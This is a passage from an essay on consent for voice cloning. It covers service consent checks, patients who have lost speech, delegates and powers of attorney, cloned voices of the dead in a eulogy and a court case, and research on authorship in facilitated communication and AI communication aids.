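A consent recording is useful in a later dispute only if the service can connect it to a person, a clone and a date. The record returned in OpenAI's *Create voice consent* contains an identifier, a label chosen by the customer, a language and a creation time. Microsoft's "personal voice" service, which lets businesses clone a speaker's voice, also stores the names of the speaker and the company, and nobody can change either name later. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes keeping the recording with the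 speaker's full name. None of these descriptions includes a purpose or an expiry date for the consent.

An archive of consent recordings is a risk because it holds clean samples that could be used for cloning, many of them labelled with the speakers' names. A service should encrypt the recordings, limit who can listen to them and delete them when it no longer needs the evidence. Biometric privacy law, covered later, may require some of these steps.

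Withdrawal is the least developed part of these systems. According to the developer guide to xAI's *Custom Voices*, deleting a voice also removes the audio it was made from, and any later request to use the voice fails. But only the account holder can delete a voice, so a voice actor who records her consent for an advertising agency's account has to ask the agency to do it. A better service would give her a receipt when she records, with a way to suspend the clone without the agency's cooperation. Even then, deletion can't recall audio that the agency has already distributed.

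People who rely on a clone have the opposite worry, that someone else will shut it down. When PlayHT closed, its users lost their voice clones and had no direct way to move them, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page by its competitor ElevenLabs. A person who has lost her speech can't record a new sample as a podcaster could, so she needs her own copy of the original recordings, stored outside the company that made the clone.

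A stronger check also doesn't automatically apply to existing clones. Clones that Speechify created when it accepted a stated name and email address as consent still work after the September change. The company could have asked their owners to record a phrase, but that would have cut off some legitimate users, including any who can no longer speak.

### What the owner has agreed to

The phrases differ in what they commit the speaker to, and most of them commit the speaker to very little.

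| Service | Words the speaker reads | Who or what they name | What they authorise | Source of the recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A fixed sentence | OpenAI | Creating a synthetic voice model | Uploaded file |
| Microsoft | A template with names filled in | The speaker and the company | Creating and using a synthetic voice | Uploaded file or recording in the portal |
| Speechify | A single-use phrase | Depends on the phrase issued | Depends on the phrase issued | File sent by the developer |
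| xAI | A short passphrase | Nobody, in the published example | Nothing explicit | Live recording in the console |
| Hugging Face | A newly written sentence | The cloning model | Using that model with the voice | Live microphone recommended |

OpenAI's sentence mentions OpenAI but not the customer, who will decide what the clone says. Microsoft's is more informative because the speaker has to say which company will use the voice. But she declares only that she is "aware" of the plan, and people can be aware of things they object to. Microsoft treats the statement as explicit consent, and in context most speakers will probably mean it that way, but "I agree" would be clearer and just as short.

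xAI's published example is "My voice is my key", which contains no agreement at all. It is a password. For someone cloning their own voice through their own account this may be enough, since recording the sample for that purpose is good evidence of consent. It would be poor evidence for a hired speaker who reads the line because a client asked her to. xAI also states that nobody can clone a voice from an existing recording, yet its guide for enterprise customers describes sending an audio file and lists no field for a consent recording. Any consent check for those customers must therefore happen outside the request itself, perhaps through a contract. The announcement even advertises the product for people who have lost the ability to speak, who would need exactly the kind of existing recording that it rules out.

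None of the published wordings mentions a purpose, an audience or an end date. Suppose an actor reads OpenAI's consent sentence because a publisher wants her voice for a children's audiobook. Three years later, the publisher uses the same clone for debt-collection calls. Her consent recording is genuine, her voice matches the sample, and the sentence doesn't distinguish between the two uses. She may have a contract that forbids the calls, but the cloning service hasn't seen it. OpenAI's system also accepts one consent recording for several clones of the same speaker. This is convenient when the first clone sounds wrong, but it leaves her with no record of how many versions exist.

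A fuller statement would take only a few more seconds to read: "I, Maria Lopes, agree that Northgate Clinic may use a copy of my voice to read appointment reminders to its patients until 30 June 2027." Without any judgement, software can lock the clone to the clinic's account, stop it on 1 July and restrict calls to numbers on the patient list. Deciding whether a script is an appointment reminder is harder, but an AI system could do it by comparing each script with the stated purpose before speaking. A tired or nervous speaker is more likely to misread a longer statement, so the service could keep the spoken part short and have the owner approve the details on screen.

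Even a well-drafted permission to make a clone covers only the sound of the voice and any uses it lists. It doesn't make every sentence the clone later speaks the owner's own. Hugging Face recognises part of this problem when it advises services to change the wording of the permission if they will save the recording and use the voice to speak arbitrary text later. In Speechify's system, for example, a later request for speech consists mainly of text and the clone's identification number. The number shows that a clone exists, but not who wrote the text or whether the owner has seen it.

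Maria Lopes doesn't approve each sentence the way a patient who types what her own device says does, so the clinic's system has to rely on standing permission, which is consent given once for many later utterances. Her permission covers a reminder about Tuesday's appointment. If the clinic wants her voice to tell patients that she personally recommends a new treatment, it has to ask her first.

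## Consent from people who have lost speech, from delegates and for the dead

Maria Lopes can record her consent by reading it aloud, and she can refuse over the phone if the clinic wants to go beyond what she permitted. Many of the people with the best reasons to want a voice clone can do neither, because they have lost their speech to illness or surgery.

Someone with no speech fails the check because they can't read the phrase aloud. Someone whose speech has slurred may manage to read it but still fails because their voice no longer matches the old recordings, and that change is why they want the clone.

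### What can replace the spoken phrase

Finding a voice sample is often the easier part. In 2018 a campaign called Project Revoice cloned the voice of Pat Quinn, a co-founder of the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge who had never banked his voice. Fortune (2018) reported that the project used footage from his many interviews. Kowalczuk's *Help someone speak again* describes a current ElevenLabs scheme in which volunteers clean up old voicemails and home videos for people who have lost their speech. MND Australia's *Voice and message banking* warns patients that results vary and that the new voice may not sound like their natural one.

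Nobody recorded those voicemails to have their voice cloned, so the recordings aren't evidence of consent. Consent has to come from another source, and in an early test of OpenAI's voice-cloning software it came through a hospital.

In August 2023, Alexis Bogan, a preschool teaching assistant in Rhode Island, had surgery to remove a tumour that was pressing on her brain stem. The operation damaged her tongue muscles and vocal cords. *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that doctors at the hospital group Lifespan were looking for a patient to try OpenAI's unreleased Voice Engine. They asked Bogan and she agreed. She found a high school project video in which she explained how to make a pasta salad, and the doctors gave the software 15 seconds of it. They used so little because kitchen noises spoiled other parts and because they wanted to know whether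 a future patient could manage with one short voicemail. In April 2024 they gave her a phone app that only she could use. When she typed "ha ha ha ha", she heard something like her old laugh, and she was soon using the app about 40 times a day.

Developers now advertise voice cloning from three seconds of audio rather than fifteen, but the arrangement for consent has dated less. Jeff Harris, who led the product at OpenAI, told O'Brien that the company planned a voice authentication tool so that people could copy only their own voices. He acknowledged that this might shut out a patient like Bogan, so OpenAI would need "high-trust relationships", especially with medical providers. In effect, the hospital would ask the patient and the company would take the hospital's word. This was easy in Bogan's case because she could still make herself understood in a quiet room.

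ElevenLabs uses manual verification for patients who have lost speech. In its usual check for a professional clone, the voice's owner reads aloud several lines of text shown in an image. According to ElevenLabs, an owner who has failed this check or can't attempt it may request a manual review, which takes longer. *Request PVC manual verification* describes a request made up of uploaded documents and an optional note. Customers have to ask the support team which documents to send.

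ALS News Today's *An AI voice can improve quality of life for people with ALS* describes two patients' experiences. Todd, whose speech had changed, asked for help and passed verification after several attempts. Another man could no longer speak, but his former employer had hours of recordings from his work as a trainer. His wife wrote on social media that they had to submit extra forms, including a doctor's statement that his voice was unintelligible.

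The doctor's statement is useful because it explains why the ordinary evidence is missing, and a fraudster would have trouble getting one. But it doesn't establish that the husband wants a clone, and his wife might want it more than he does. Unless one of the other forms came from him, the reviewer still wouldn't know what he thought.

Charities also vouch for patients, though mostly for their diagnosis. ElevenLabs' *Expanding access* explains that people apply for a free licence through a partner organisation that covers their region and condition. In Britain, the MND Association (2025) issues an access code either to the person with the disease or to a professional supporting them, so it may never hear from the patient. The MSA Trust, a charity for people with multiple system atrophy, a degenerative disease that can affect speech, authorises accounts in a similar way. The Trust's guidance,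 *An update on Voice Banking for healthcare professionals* (Haworth, Byrne and Rushton, 2025), points out that the terms of service are an agreement between the patient and ElevenLabs. A code controls only who gets the service free, so someone who wants to clone a stranger's voice can pay for an ordinary account.

A clinician could supply the missing evidence by stating, in two or three sentences, that she asked the patient without the family in the room, how he answered, and what he agreed to.

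How a person who has lost speech gives consent depends on what they can do. A fluent user of a speech-generating device can write the permission in her own words, which is better evidence than reading out a sentence the company wrote, because she has to decide what to allow. The main risk is that someone else typed it, so a reviewer should watch her write, in person or by video. It doesn't matter that the device reads the statement in a stock voice. Sarah Ezekiel could approve her rebuilt voice by looking at letters on a screen.

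Some people can give only a yes or a no, perhaps by looking up or blinking. The clinician should first check that the signal is reliable by asking questions whose answers she already knows, with yes and no equally often correct and in no pattern. Someone who answered ten such questions at random would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts, and at least nine right about once in 93. She can then ask about the clone twice, with yes meaning consent in one question and refusal in the other. If a man signals yes to "Do you want your tablet to use your old voice?" and, some minutes later, yes to "Would you rather keep the voice it has now?", he may be tired or just agreeing with everything, and she should come back another day. A third signal for "I'm not sure" makes a false yes less likely. Anyone who wants the clone made shouldn't ask these questions.

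A yes given like this covers only the question asked. If he agreed to use his old voice on his own tablet, he hasn't agreed that his daughter may compose messages in it or keep it after he dies. Those are separate questions and harder to ask.

### The rules at Boston Children's Hospital

The Jay S. Fishman ALS Augmentative Communication Program treats adults at Boston Children's Hospital and routinely asks them who may have access to a clone of their voice and what those people may do with it, both during the patient's life and afterwards. Under the January 2026 version of the hospital's *Guiding Principles on Voice Cloning and Integration into Augmentative Communication Technologies*, patients make these decisions, and staff review the consent documents every year, or sooner if a patient's health changes significantly. According to Boston College's *Figure of Speech*, the program's director,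 the speech pathologist John Costello, and the clinicians he has trained have helped several thousand people keep the sound of their own voices.

The clinic's strictest rule is that it won't normally put a clone on a device that the patient and the patient's delegate don't own and fully control. Communication aids are often borrowed, and a clone left on a returned device could end up with the next borrower. A patient who still wants a clone on borrowed equipment must have a written plan to bring the device back to the clinic, even if someone else lent it, so that staff can delete the clone and restore the standard voice. A copy may still remain on the cloning company's servers.

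That copy is one reason for the handout that goes with the rules. It suggests that patients name a custodian to manage the clone if they no longer can, and say who else may have access and whether that should differ between incapacity and death. Patients can let others create new speech with the clone or only replay existing messages. They can also say whether it may move to another device or owner, when someone should deactivate or delete the account, and whether anyone may use the voice after their death, such as for a memorial. Staff put the answers in the medical record and suggest reviewing them at clinic visits.

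The choice between new speech and replay is the most useful of these, and none of the consent phrases that cloning services publish includes it. Without that choice, families might not distinguish between replaying a husband's recorded "good morning" and having his clone say a new sentence that his widow wrote.

The arrangement is weaker on enforcement. The handout describes the custodian as having a legal right to manage the clone, but a note in a hospital record may not create that right. A cloning company that has never seen the note will probably deal with whoever has the password. Boston Children's Hospital does tell patients to check that the company's terms fit their wishes.

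The handout also quotes earlier patients and relatives, whose wishes conflicted when the clinic raised the subject. One person told the staff, "I don't want messages created in my voice that I never really said". Another was happy for the family to keep the clone because "they will have lots of laughs at my expense". One offered his voice to anyone who lacked one, if they didn't mind sounding like "a bozo south shore guy". Someone else wanted the credentials deleted at death, since people could listen to old recordings. One person worried about bank accounts that open by voice, and another about a son with a mental illness who might create messages.

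These quotations show that no single default would suit every patient, and that staff can't use a diagnosis to work out what someone wants. The clinic chose the quotations, so they aren't evidence of how common each view is.

Relatives made some of the warmest remarks, and these need the most care. One person knew "he" would want to give a toast at their daughter's wedding and promised to make sure he did. Another missed hearing her husband say "I love you babe" and wanted to create the sentence and listen to it. He seems to have been alive when she said this. If so, she could ask him, and if he agreed, the sentence would be his even though she had typed it.

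### Review and withdrawal

A yearly review is sensible because relationships change as well as health. A man who named his wife as custodian may since have divorced her. But a missed review shouldn't turn off the voice he talks with. It would be better to pause other people's use of the clone and let him keep using it until somebody has spoken to him.

Withdrawal needs a similar distinction, between stopping use of the voice and deleting the clone. If he has let his daughter send messages in his voice and now seems to be signalling that he wants her to stop, she should stop even if the signal is unclear, because little is lost while someone asks him again. He may not be able to make another clone, so before deleting it a service should get a clear answer from him, repeated on a second day. If a delegate asks to delete a clone that a living person still uses, the service should treat this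 as a request to take away that person's speech, and a dispute over the subscription isn't a good enough reason to grant it.

In late ALS, a person can lose even reliable eye movements. After that, nobody can review his consent with him, and others must rely on the answers he has already given. Clinics therefore have good reason to ask patients early about the use of their voices after incapacity and death, while they can still give complicated answers.

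### Capacity, and what a delegate can authorise

People who can't speak can often still make decisions. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision when it needs to be made. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate their decision by any means, including blinking. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, requires others to give practicable help before concluding that someone lacks it, and doesn't treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. American states word their tests differently, but doctors there look for much the same abilities.

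A person deciding about a clone of her voice needs to understand that it can say things she never said, that other people may be able to use it, and that it may outlast her. She doesn't have to understand neural networks.

Because capacity depends on the decision, a person may be able to give one permission and not another. ALS sometimes comes with a form of dementia. A man in the early stages of that dementia might know that he prefers his old voice on his tablet but be unable to weigh up what his sons might do with it in ten years. The clinic can act on his preference and record that it has no answer from him about his sons' future use of the voice.

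When someone lacks capacity, a delegate can decide by one of two standards. Under substituted judgement, the delegate tries to decide as the person would have, based on her values and past statements. Under the best-interests standard, the delegate chooses what would be best for her now. The two overlap in practice. English law uses best interests but requires the decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes, while many American states start from substituted judgement and turn to best interests when nobody knows what she would have wanted.

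The standards can still lead to opposite decisions. Imagine a retired radio announcer with advanced dementia who asks for things by tapping pictures on a tablet. She spent her career refusing to let stations reuse recordings of her voice. The tablet's stock voice now upsets her, but an old tape of her own voice calms her. Deciding as she would have decided probably rules out cloning her voice, even though her present interests favour it.

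Either standard could support a clone that she operates herself. Her care team might reasonably treat it like any other part of a communication aid, since she chooses to ask for a drink when she taps the picture of a cup. Both standards offer weaker support for new sentences that someone else composes for the clone. Saying something might be good for her, but that isn't evidence that she means it. Substituted judgement gets closer because it aims at her own view, but it produces the delegate's belief about her view. The delegate can express that belief accurately by saying in his own voice, "I think Mum would want the house to go to Ruth." If the clone says "I want the house to go to Ruth", the listener doesn't know that this is a guess.

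An AI system should speak new words in a person's voice only if that person gave permission while they had capacity. Ideally, they also specified who may write the words and for which occasions.

A power of attorney lets someone make decisions for another person, and it can remain in force after she loses capacity. But authority over her money or care doesn't plainly include authority to speak in her voice. An attorney for her finances could pay for the cloning service and perhaps close the account, and an attorney for her health could agree to a communication aid. Suppose the financial attorney sells her house. He can sign as her attorney without sounding like her, and the buyer then knows that she isn't making the decision herself. If he has her clone phone the buyer to say "I've decided to sell", he hides who made the decision, which is what the buyer would most want to check. A court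 might read a broadly worded power more generously, but an assistant shouldn't assume so when the attorney can get the same result by writing in his own name. Some decisions are outside these powers altogether. The Mental Capacity Act, for example, doesn't let an attorney vote or consent to marriage on her behalf.

| Source of permission | A clone for the owner's own device | New sentences that someone else composes |
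| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner, with capacity | Yes | Yes, within the limits she sets |
| Instructions she wrote earlier | Yes, if they cover it | Only of the kinds they describe |
| A custodian she named for the voice | Yes, within her instructions | Only if she said the custodian may compose |
| An attorney for health and care | Probably, as part of her care | Not on that power alone |
| An attorney for money | Can pay for one | Not on that power alone |
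| A relative with no appointment | Can supply recordings and help others judge what she would want | No |

An assistant that receives a power of attorney as proof of permission should ask what the document authorises. In most cases, it can meet the requester's legitimate needs by offering to write "as attorney for Mrs Hale".

### Three voices after death

A power of attorney ends at death, when executors take over the person's property. Local statutes, which a later section covers, determine whether executors also acquire any right over the person's voice. Charities, clinicians and families have had to decide these matters with little guidance.

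Relatives have asked the MSA Trust to pay for the download of a banked voice after the person has died. The Trust declines because, as Haworth and colleagues explain, the person with the disease creates the voice for their own use. It doesn't forbid families to pay for the download themselves. The question is likely to keep coming up, because three-quarters of the people who answered the Trust's survey a year after banking weren't using their voices, most commonly because they could still talk well enough. Someone can easily die with a finished voice that nobody has downloaded. But if the voice is already on a tablet, the family keeps access, and the Trust says it has no authority over what they do. So whether a widow can use her husband's voice may depend on whether he had installed it, which has little to do with what he wanted.

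*Delivering a eulogy using voice design* (O'Sullivan, 2025), published by the Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists, describes a London speech therapy team's work with J, a 72-year-old patient who was losing her speech to a disease that weakens the muscles of the mouth and throat. By the time she had the right diagnosis, it was too late for ordinary voice banking, but her phone still held at least 20 minutes of voice memos she had recorded for friends during the Covid lockdowns. A company built a voice from these, and the team thought it sounded just like her. She died just before they could install it on her device.

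J's friends wrote a eulogy in the first person, and the therapists helped her executors play it at the funeral in her voice. Nobody had asked J about this, but the executors agreed that she would have supported it, given her morbid and playful sense of humour. The company's terms required only that artificial voices be clearly identified. O'Sullivan found the congregation transfixed. One friend said "it certainly helped that the words were absolutely her", and another was glad to remember J as she had sounded before her illness. These opinions come from people who had approved of the plan or been close to those who did, and O'Sullivan doesn't mention any mourner who disliked it. Still, the congregation had come to remember her, and no one had to make a decision based on what they heard.

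In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, got stuck writing her statement for the sentencing and kept hearing in her head what he would say, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025). In May 2025 she played the Arizona court a video in which an AI copy of her brother, with his face and voice, spoke a script she had written. It began by explaining that AI had recreated him, and it included the line "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives". Judge Todd Lang told the court, "I loved that AI." Prosecutors had asked for nine years, and he sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half.

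On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and it reflected what she believed he would have said. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reported that the state and the family also argued that the video clearly credited her. The judges held that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice. The copy had also called itself a true representation of him, and "no disclaimer could cure that error". The judges did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video. The lawyer Evan Brown's case summary, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice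 but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026), describes the fault as one of attribution.

The ruling protects a defendant's right to a fair sentencing, so it doesn't decide whether a family may make such a video for themselves. But it shows how much the voice can add to a script. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing. Everyone would hear a sister describing what she thinks her brother would have said.

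### Consent inferred from character

J's executors and Pelkey's sister both reasoned that, although the person had never agreed to this, anyone who knew them could tell that they would have. According to Court TV, Wales said everyone who knew her brother agreed that the video was true to how he would have thought.

There is a reasonable case for the inference. Friends know things about a person that no form records, and J's humour was evidence of how she would have felt. Most people will die without having filled in anything like the Boston handout, and J never had the chance. Always treating silence as refusal would overrule people who would have loved the idea, just as treating it as agreement overrules those who would have hated it. Relatives also make far graver decisions based on what they know of a person's character, such as whether a doctor should withdraw treatment.

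The medical comparison is limited because someone must decide whether to treat an unconscious patient, even on poor evidence. Nobody has to recreate a dead person's voice, since a friend can read the eulogy and the family can say what they believe in their own voices.

Agreement among friends is also a weaker check than it seems, because they tend to share the same memories and grief, and often the same wish to hear the voice again. The one person who could contradict them is dead. J couldn't reject a line of her eulogy the way Chil, the man with three words in Goodwin's study, could reject his daughter-in-law's first version of what he meant. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports a related objection from Kathleen Coleman, a Harvard classicist who teaches a course on loss. She said on a panel with Wales that, however sure the scriptwriter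 is, "nobody is ever completely predictable".

A person's character is also better evidence that they would have approved of a kind of act than that they would have said a particular sentence. J's sense of humour suggests she would have approved of a eulogy from beyond the grave, but her friends can't tell from it whether she would have made a given joke about her sister.

Wales seems to have understood this danger. She told the Harvard audience that she left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would say. She didn't have him forgive Horcasitas or ask for a particular sentence, because she didn't know whether he would have. The script included only a general line about forgiveness, yet Lang spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas". He also remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence, treating Wales's deliberate omission as evidence.

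Lang knew who wrote the script but still gave the view it expressed weight as Pelkey's. He told the family that "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", according to KSL's *He was killed in a road-rage shooting*. Wales also had an interest in the outcome. She said she wanted the longest sentence the law allowed, and she told Gault that she meant the video to sway the judge.

The evidence required should therefore be stronger when the audience might do more on the strength of the words. If the person left instructions, the system should follow them, even if the person refused permission and the family finds that painful. If they left none, inference from their character seems good enough for an occasion like J's funeral, provided the listeners know who wrote the words and nobody will rely on them. It isn't good enough when the audience is a court, an insurer, a reader of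 a will or an electorate, and it shouldn't be used to forgive, accuse or promise on a dead person's behalf.

An assistant that gets such a request can ask whether the person ever said anything about it, who will hear the result, and whether anyone close to the person objects. If the answers don't support speaking in the person's voice, it can still write the same thoughts for a relative to say as their own, or find a passage in the real recordings that suits the occasion. J had left 20 minutes of recordings, all addressed to her friends.

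## Checking that the words are the person's own

J's friends knew they had written her eulogy, but a helper in facilitated communication can write someone else's messages without realising it. The helper, or facilitator, supports a disabled person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while that person points to letters on a keyboard or printed board. Supporters believe the technique reveals abilities hidden by autism or another disability, but controlled tests have repeatedly found that the helper is choosing the letters.

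When a person types with a helper's hand on his wrist and a communication aid speaks the messages in a clone of his voice, the words may be the helper's. This can happen even if the clone is properly authorised, the right person is using the device, and his own finger touches every key. If he typed his permission for the clone in the same way, the consent may also be the helper's.

### The message-passing test

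Watching two people type together doesn't reveal which of them is choosing the letters, so researchers control what each of them knows. In a message-passing test, the tester might first show both people a picture of a key and ask the disabled person to type its name with the usual help. This checks that the pair can do the task. The tester then puts up a screen so that neither can see the other's picture, shows the disabled person a spoon and the helper a cup, and asks the disabled person to type what he saw.

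If the pair types "spoon", which only the person saw, the information came from the person. If they type "cup", which only the helper saw, it came from the helper. A blank, a jumble of letters or an unrelated word doesn't identify a source, so the tester repeats the exercise with other pictures. In some trials the helper sees no picture, and in others the person types alone.

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested the 12 people living at an institution with an autism programme who seemed best at facilitated communication, along with nine of their helpers. The person and the helper were each shown a picture, and the person was asked to label theirs. When the two pictures differed, the only pictures labelled correctly were the ones the helpers had seen. None of the 12 could label the pictures without help.

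According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website run by critics of the technique, nine of the 12 had regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations with help. Yet in 180 trials, no pair gave a clearly correct answer that could have come only from the disabled person's picture. The researchers had expected to find at least some evidence that the messages were genuine. The helpers had believed firmly in the technique, and the results devastated them.

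The researchers asked the 12 participants for consent to the study through facilitated typing, and all agreed. But since nobody had yet established whose words those were, the team also sought permission from parents, guardians or the institution's consent committee. A service that receives permission for a voice clone through facilitated typing needs similar independent confirmation, though it should look for another way to ask the person before turning to relatives.

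Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, report that researchers attribute the typing to small, unconscious movements by the helper, perhaps like those at a séance. A helper who says "I'm only steadying his hand" can therefore be sincere and still be the author of the words.

Supporters object that testing makes people anxious and that some autistic people struggle to find an exact word on demand. These problems could explain a blank or a wrong word, but not why the wrong word would name the picture that only the helper saw.

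Saloviita and colleagues designed their test to meet these objections. They studied all 11 pupils who regularly used the technique at two schools in a Finnish city. A speech therapist whom the children knew ran the sessions, accepted approximate descriptions, and stopped if a child or helper seemed uncomfortable. She asked the helpers to shut their eyes when necessary instead of using a screen. The results didn't validate the technique for any child or helper. Two of the children could already write short words by themselves, and they did worse with help.

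School staff had judged six of the 11 children to be of normal or superior intelligence because of what they typed with help. Four sometimes resisted the help by force, or by spitting and kicking. Anyone who trusted the typed words over this resistance may have ignored the only communication that was certainly the child's own.

*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review by Ralf Schlosser and colleagues, analysed only experiments that could identify the author and reported "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, found 18 later papers, of which 15 were commentaries and three were qualitative studies that assumed the disabled person was the author. None tested authorship, so the second review shows that no published experiment had overturned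 the first review's finding.

### Professional positions and the objection to them

*Facilitated Communication*, the 2018 position statement of the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), calls the method "a discredited technique that should not be used". It tells clinicians not to treat the resulting messages as the disabled person's communication. The harms it lists include false allegations of sexual abuse and time lost from effective treatment. The committee that wrote it overlapped heavily with the 2018 review team, so the two documents aren't independent, but other research groups ran many of the experiments they rely on.

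ASHA's statement doesn't apply to people who type independently. A separate ASHA statement recommends against the rapid prompting method, in which a helper typically holds up a letterboard and gives prompts but doesn't support the person's hand. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities also opposes both methods in *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, a position it readopted in May 2026. According to that statement, there is considerable evidence that helpers write the messages in facilitated communication, while rapid prompting lacks evidence of validity and raises similar concerns.

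In 2014, the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication (ISAAC) took the position that facilitated communication is not a valid way to communicate "important life decisions", among other things. Such decisions plausibly include agreeing to a voice clone or choosing who may use it after one's death.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an American organisation run by autistic people, objected in July 2018 to a draft of ASHA's policy. ASAN, which doesn't endorse particular methods, argued that the available studies didn't justify concluding that helpers had written every message by every user, and that clinicians should assess people one at a time. It knew of schools that had already cited the draft when refusing to support a pupil's most effective way of communicating. In its response to the final policy, ASAN called the presumption that users' words are not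 their own "disrespectful and dehumanizing".

The 2018 letter also pointed out that no other communication method has had to pass message-passing tests. That includes partner-assisted scanning, in which a helper offers options one by one and the user signals when to stop. The reason for a test is that another person may be supplying the message, so the complaint is fair if diagnosis decides who gets tested. There may be reason to test when a helper reads out options and interprets a faint nod, but not when someone types alone, whatever their diagnosis.

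ASAN and ASHA are closer on individual assessment than their statements suggest. In its *FAQs*, ASHA tells clinicians that authorship testing should be independent and controlled, and a message-passing test examines a particular person with a particular helper. The two organizations disagree mainly about what to assume before anyone has done such a test. If others assume the words are the user's, a helper may end up making her decisions. If they wrongly assume the words aren't hers, she may have no other way to correct them.

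An assistant can avoid part of this dilemma by treating a person's messages differently in conversation than as evidence. For example, it can keep answering someone who types with help, and speak her messages aloud, without accepting them as proof that she agreed to sell her house.

### What eye movements can show

Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, has tried to study authorship without message-passing tests. In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020), Jaswal, Wayne and Golino fitted eye-tracking glasses to nine experienced letterboard users. An assistant read a short lesson aloud and asked questions about it. The users answered by pointing to letters on a board that the assistant held without touching them.

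The participants typically took just under a second to move from one letter to the next within correctly spelled words, and 94 per cent of the letters they chose were correct. On average, they looked at 71 per cent of the correct letters before pointing to them, usually about half a second ahead. This share ranged from 32 to 99 per cent across participants. They slowed down before new words and, like ordinary typists, were quicker with common letter pairs such as "nt" than with rare ones such as "tn".

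Jaswal and colleagues argue that cueing can't easily account for their results. The assistant would have had to signal one of 26 letters about every second, and the participant would have had to notice each signal, decode it and act on it with few mistakes. The results make letter-by-letter cueing harder to believe. But the assistant knew the lesson and heard every question, so nobody checked whether a participant could tell her something she didn't know. If she was guiding the answers, the spelling patterns might also reflect her own familiarity with English.

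Katharine Beals, who teaches in an autism programme at Drexel University, published a reply, *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication* (2021). According to The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research*, she noted that all but one of the nine could speak in short phrases. She argued that if they could also compose sophisticated sentences, they should be able to say them aloud. That assumes that a person who can say a short phrase has enough control of their speech to say a long one. In a stronger objection, she noted that Jaswal had avoided message passing partly because an unfamiliar experiment might make participants anxious, and asked why a headset wouldn't do the same.

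Another reason Jaswal and colleagues avoid the test is that participants might fail for lack of practice. Speaking children get years of practice at telling adults things the adults don't know, whereas letterboard lessons use material the helper already knows. That is a good reason to let people practise before a test, but a weaker reason not to test them at all.

Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* accepts that an assistant can influence a letterboard user. It recommends gradually reducing the assistant's role until nobody else holds the board. This seems the most useful long-term answer to the question of whose words they are.

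The dispute continued in 2026. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that Schlosser and colleagues screened more than 5,800 publications on the newer letterboard methods and found none that adequately tested authorship. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) objected that the team had excluded every other kind of evidence, including eye-tracking, and had predicted that it would find few studies or none. The criticism is partly fair, because the absence of adequate tests doesn't show that letterboard users would fail them.

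*Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, 2026) called for more research but not for more message-passing studies. Critics responded with *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (2026), and Jaswal's group replied with *Independent typers exist* (2026). David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the first commentary, told The Transmitter that message passing was "a very reasonable strategy" if researchers tested enough people to see whether it worked for some and not for others.

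When someone learns to type alone, the words they type from then on are their own. But this doesn't show who wrote their earlier, assisted messages, so an AI system shouldn't use the independent messages to authenticate a consent form from when the person typed with help.

### Language models as facilitators

A communication aid with a language model can supply words without anyone touching the user's hand. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, argue that some such uses resemble facilitated communication. They use casuistry, which means judging a new case by comparing it with a similar one that people have already judged. In their comparison, the facilitator's counterpart is the language model, whoever gives it information about the user, or both.

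In the first of two simulated conversations, ChatGPT replied to a conversation partner without any input from a user. The partner said he hated the rain and mentioned a pub crawl with a quiz on Friday. ChatGPT sympathised about the weather, called the plan exciting and asked whether he had chosen the pubs. The chat was friendly and coherent, but ChatGPT would have given the same replies if the user had hated pubs.

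The second simulation began with a profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel Comics, McDonald's and Manchester City. Each time the researchers typed "next", ChatGPT produced more small talk, such as saying the team was playing well and asking whether the listener watched its matches. This sounds more personal, so a listener has more reason to believe it. But a relative or care worker might have written the profile and wrongly guessed that she likes football. People might then befriend her over an interest she doesn't have.

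Griffiths and colleagues describe the risk as "communication without content or, more worryingly, communication with someone else's content". The simulations show that software can produce such conversations, but because nobody who uses a communication aid took part, they don't show how often devices do this or how users would respond. The researchers don't claim that every aid with a language model would work this way.

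### Where the comparison fails

The comparison with facilitated communication fails for a literate woman who reads three suggested replies and selects one because it says what she means. She knows what the device is about to say and can stop it. In facilitated communication, the helper's message is produced through the disabled person's own hand, and he may have no separate way to reject it. Griffiths and colleagues draw a similar line between a user who understands a message and chooses it or helps construct it, and one who doesn't understand what the system is producing.

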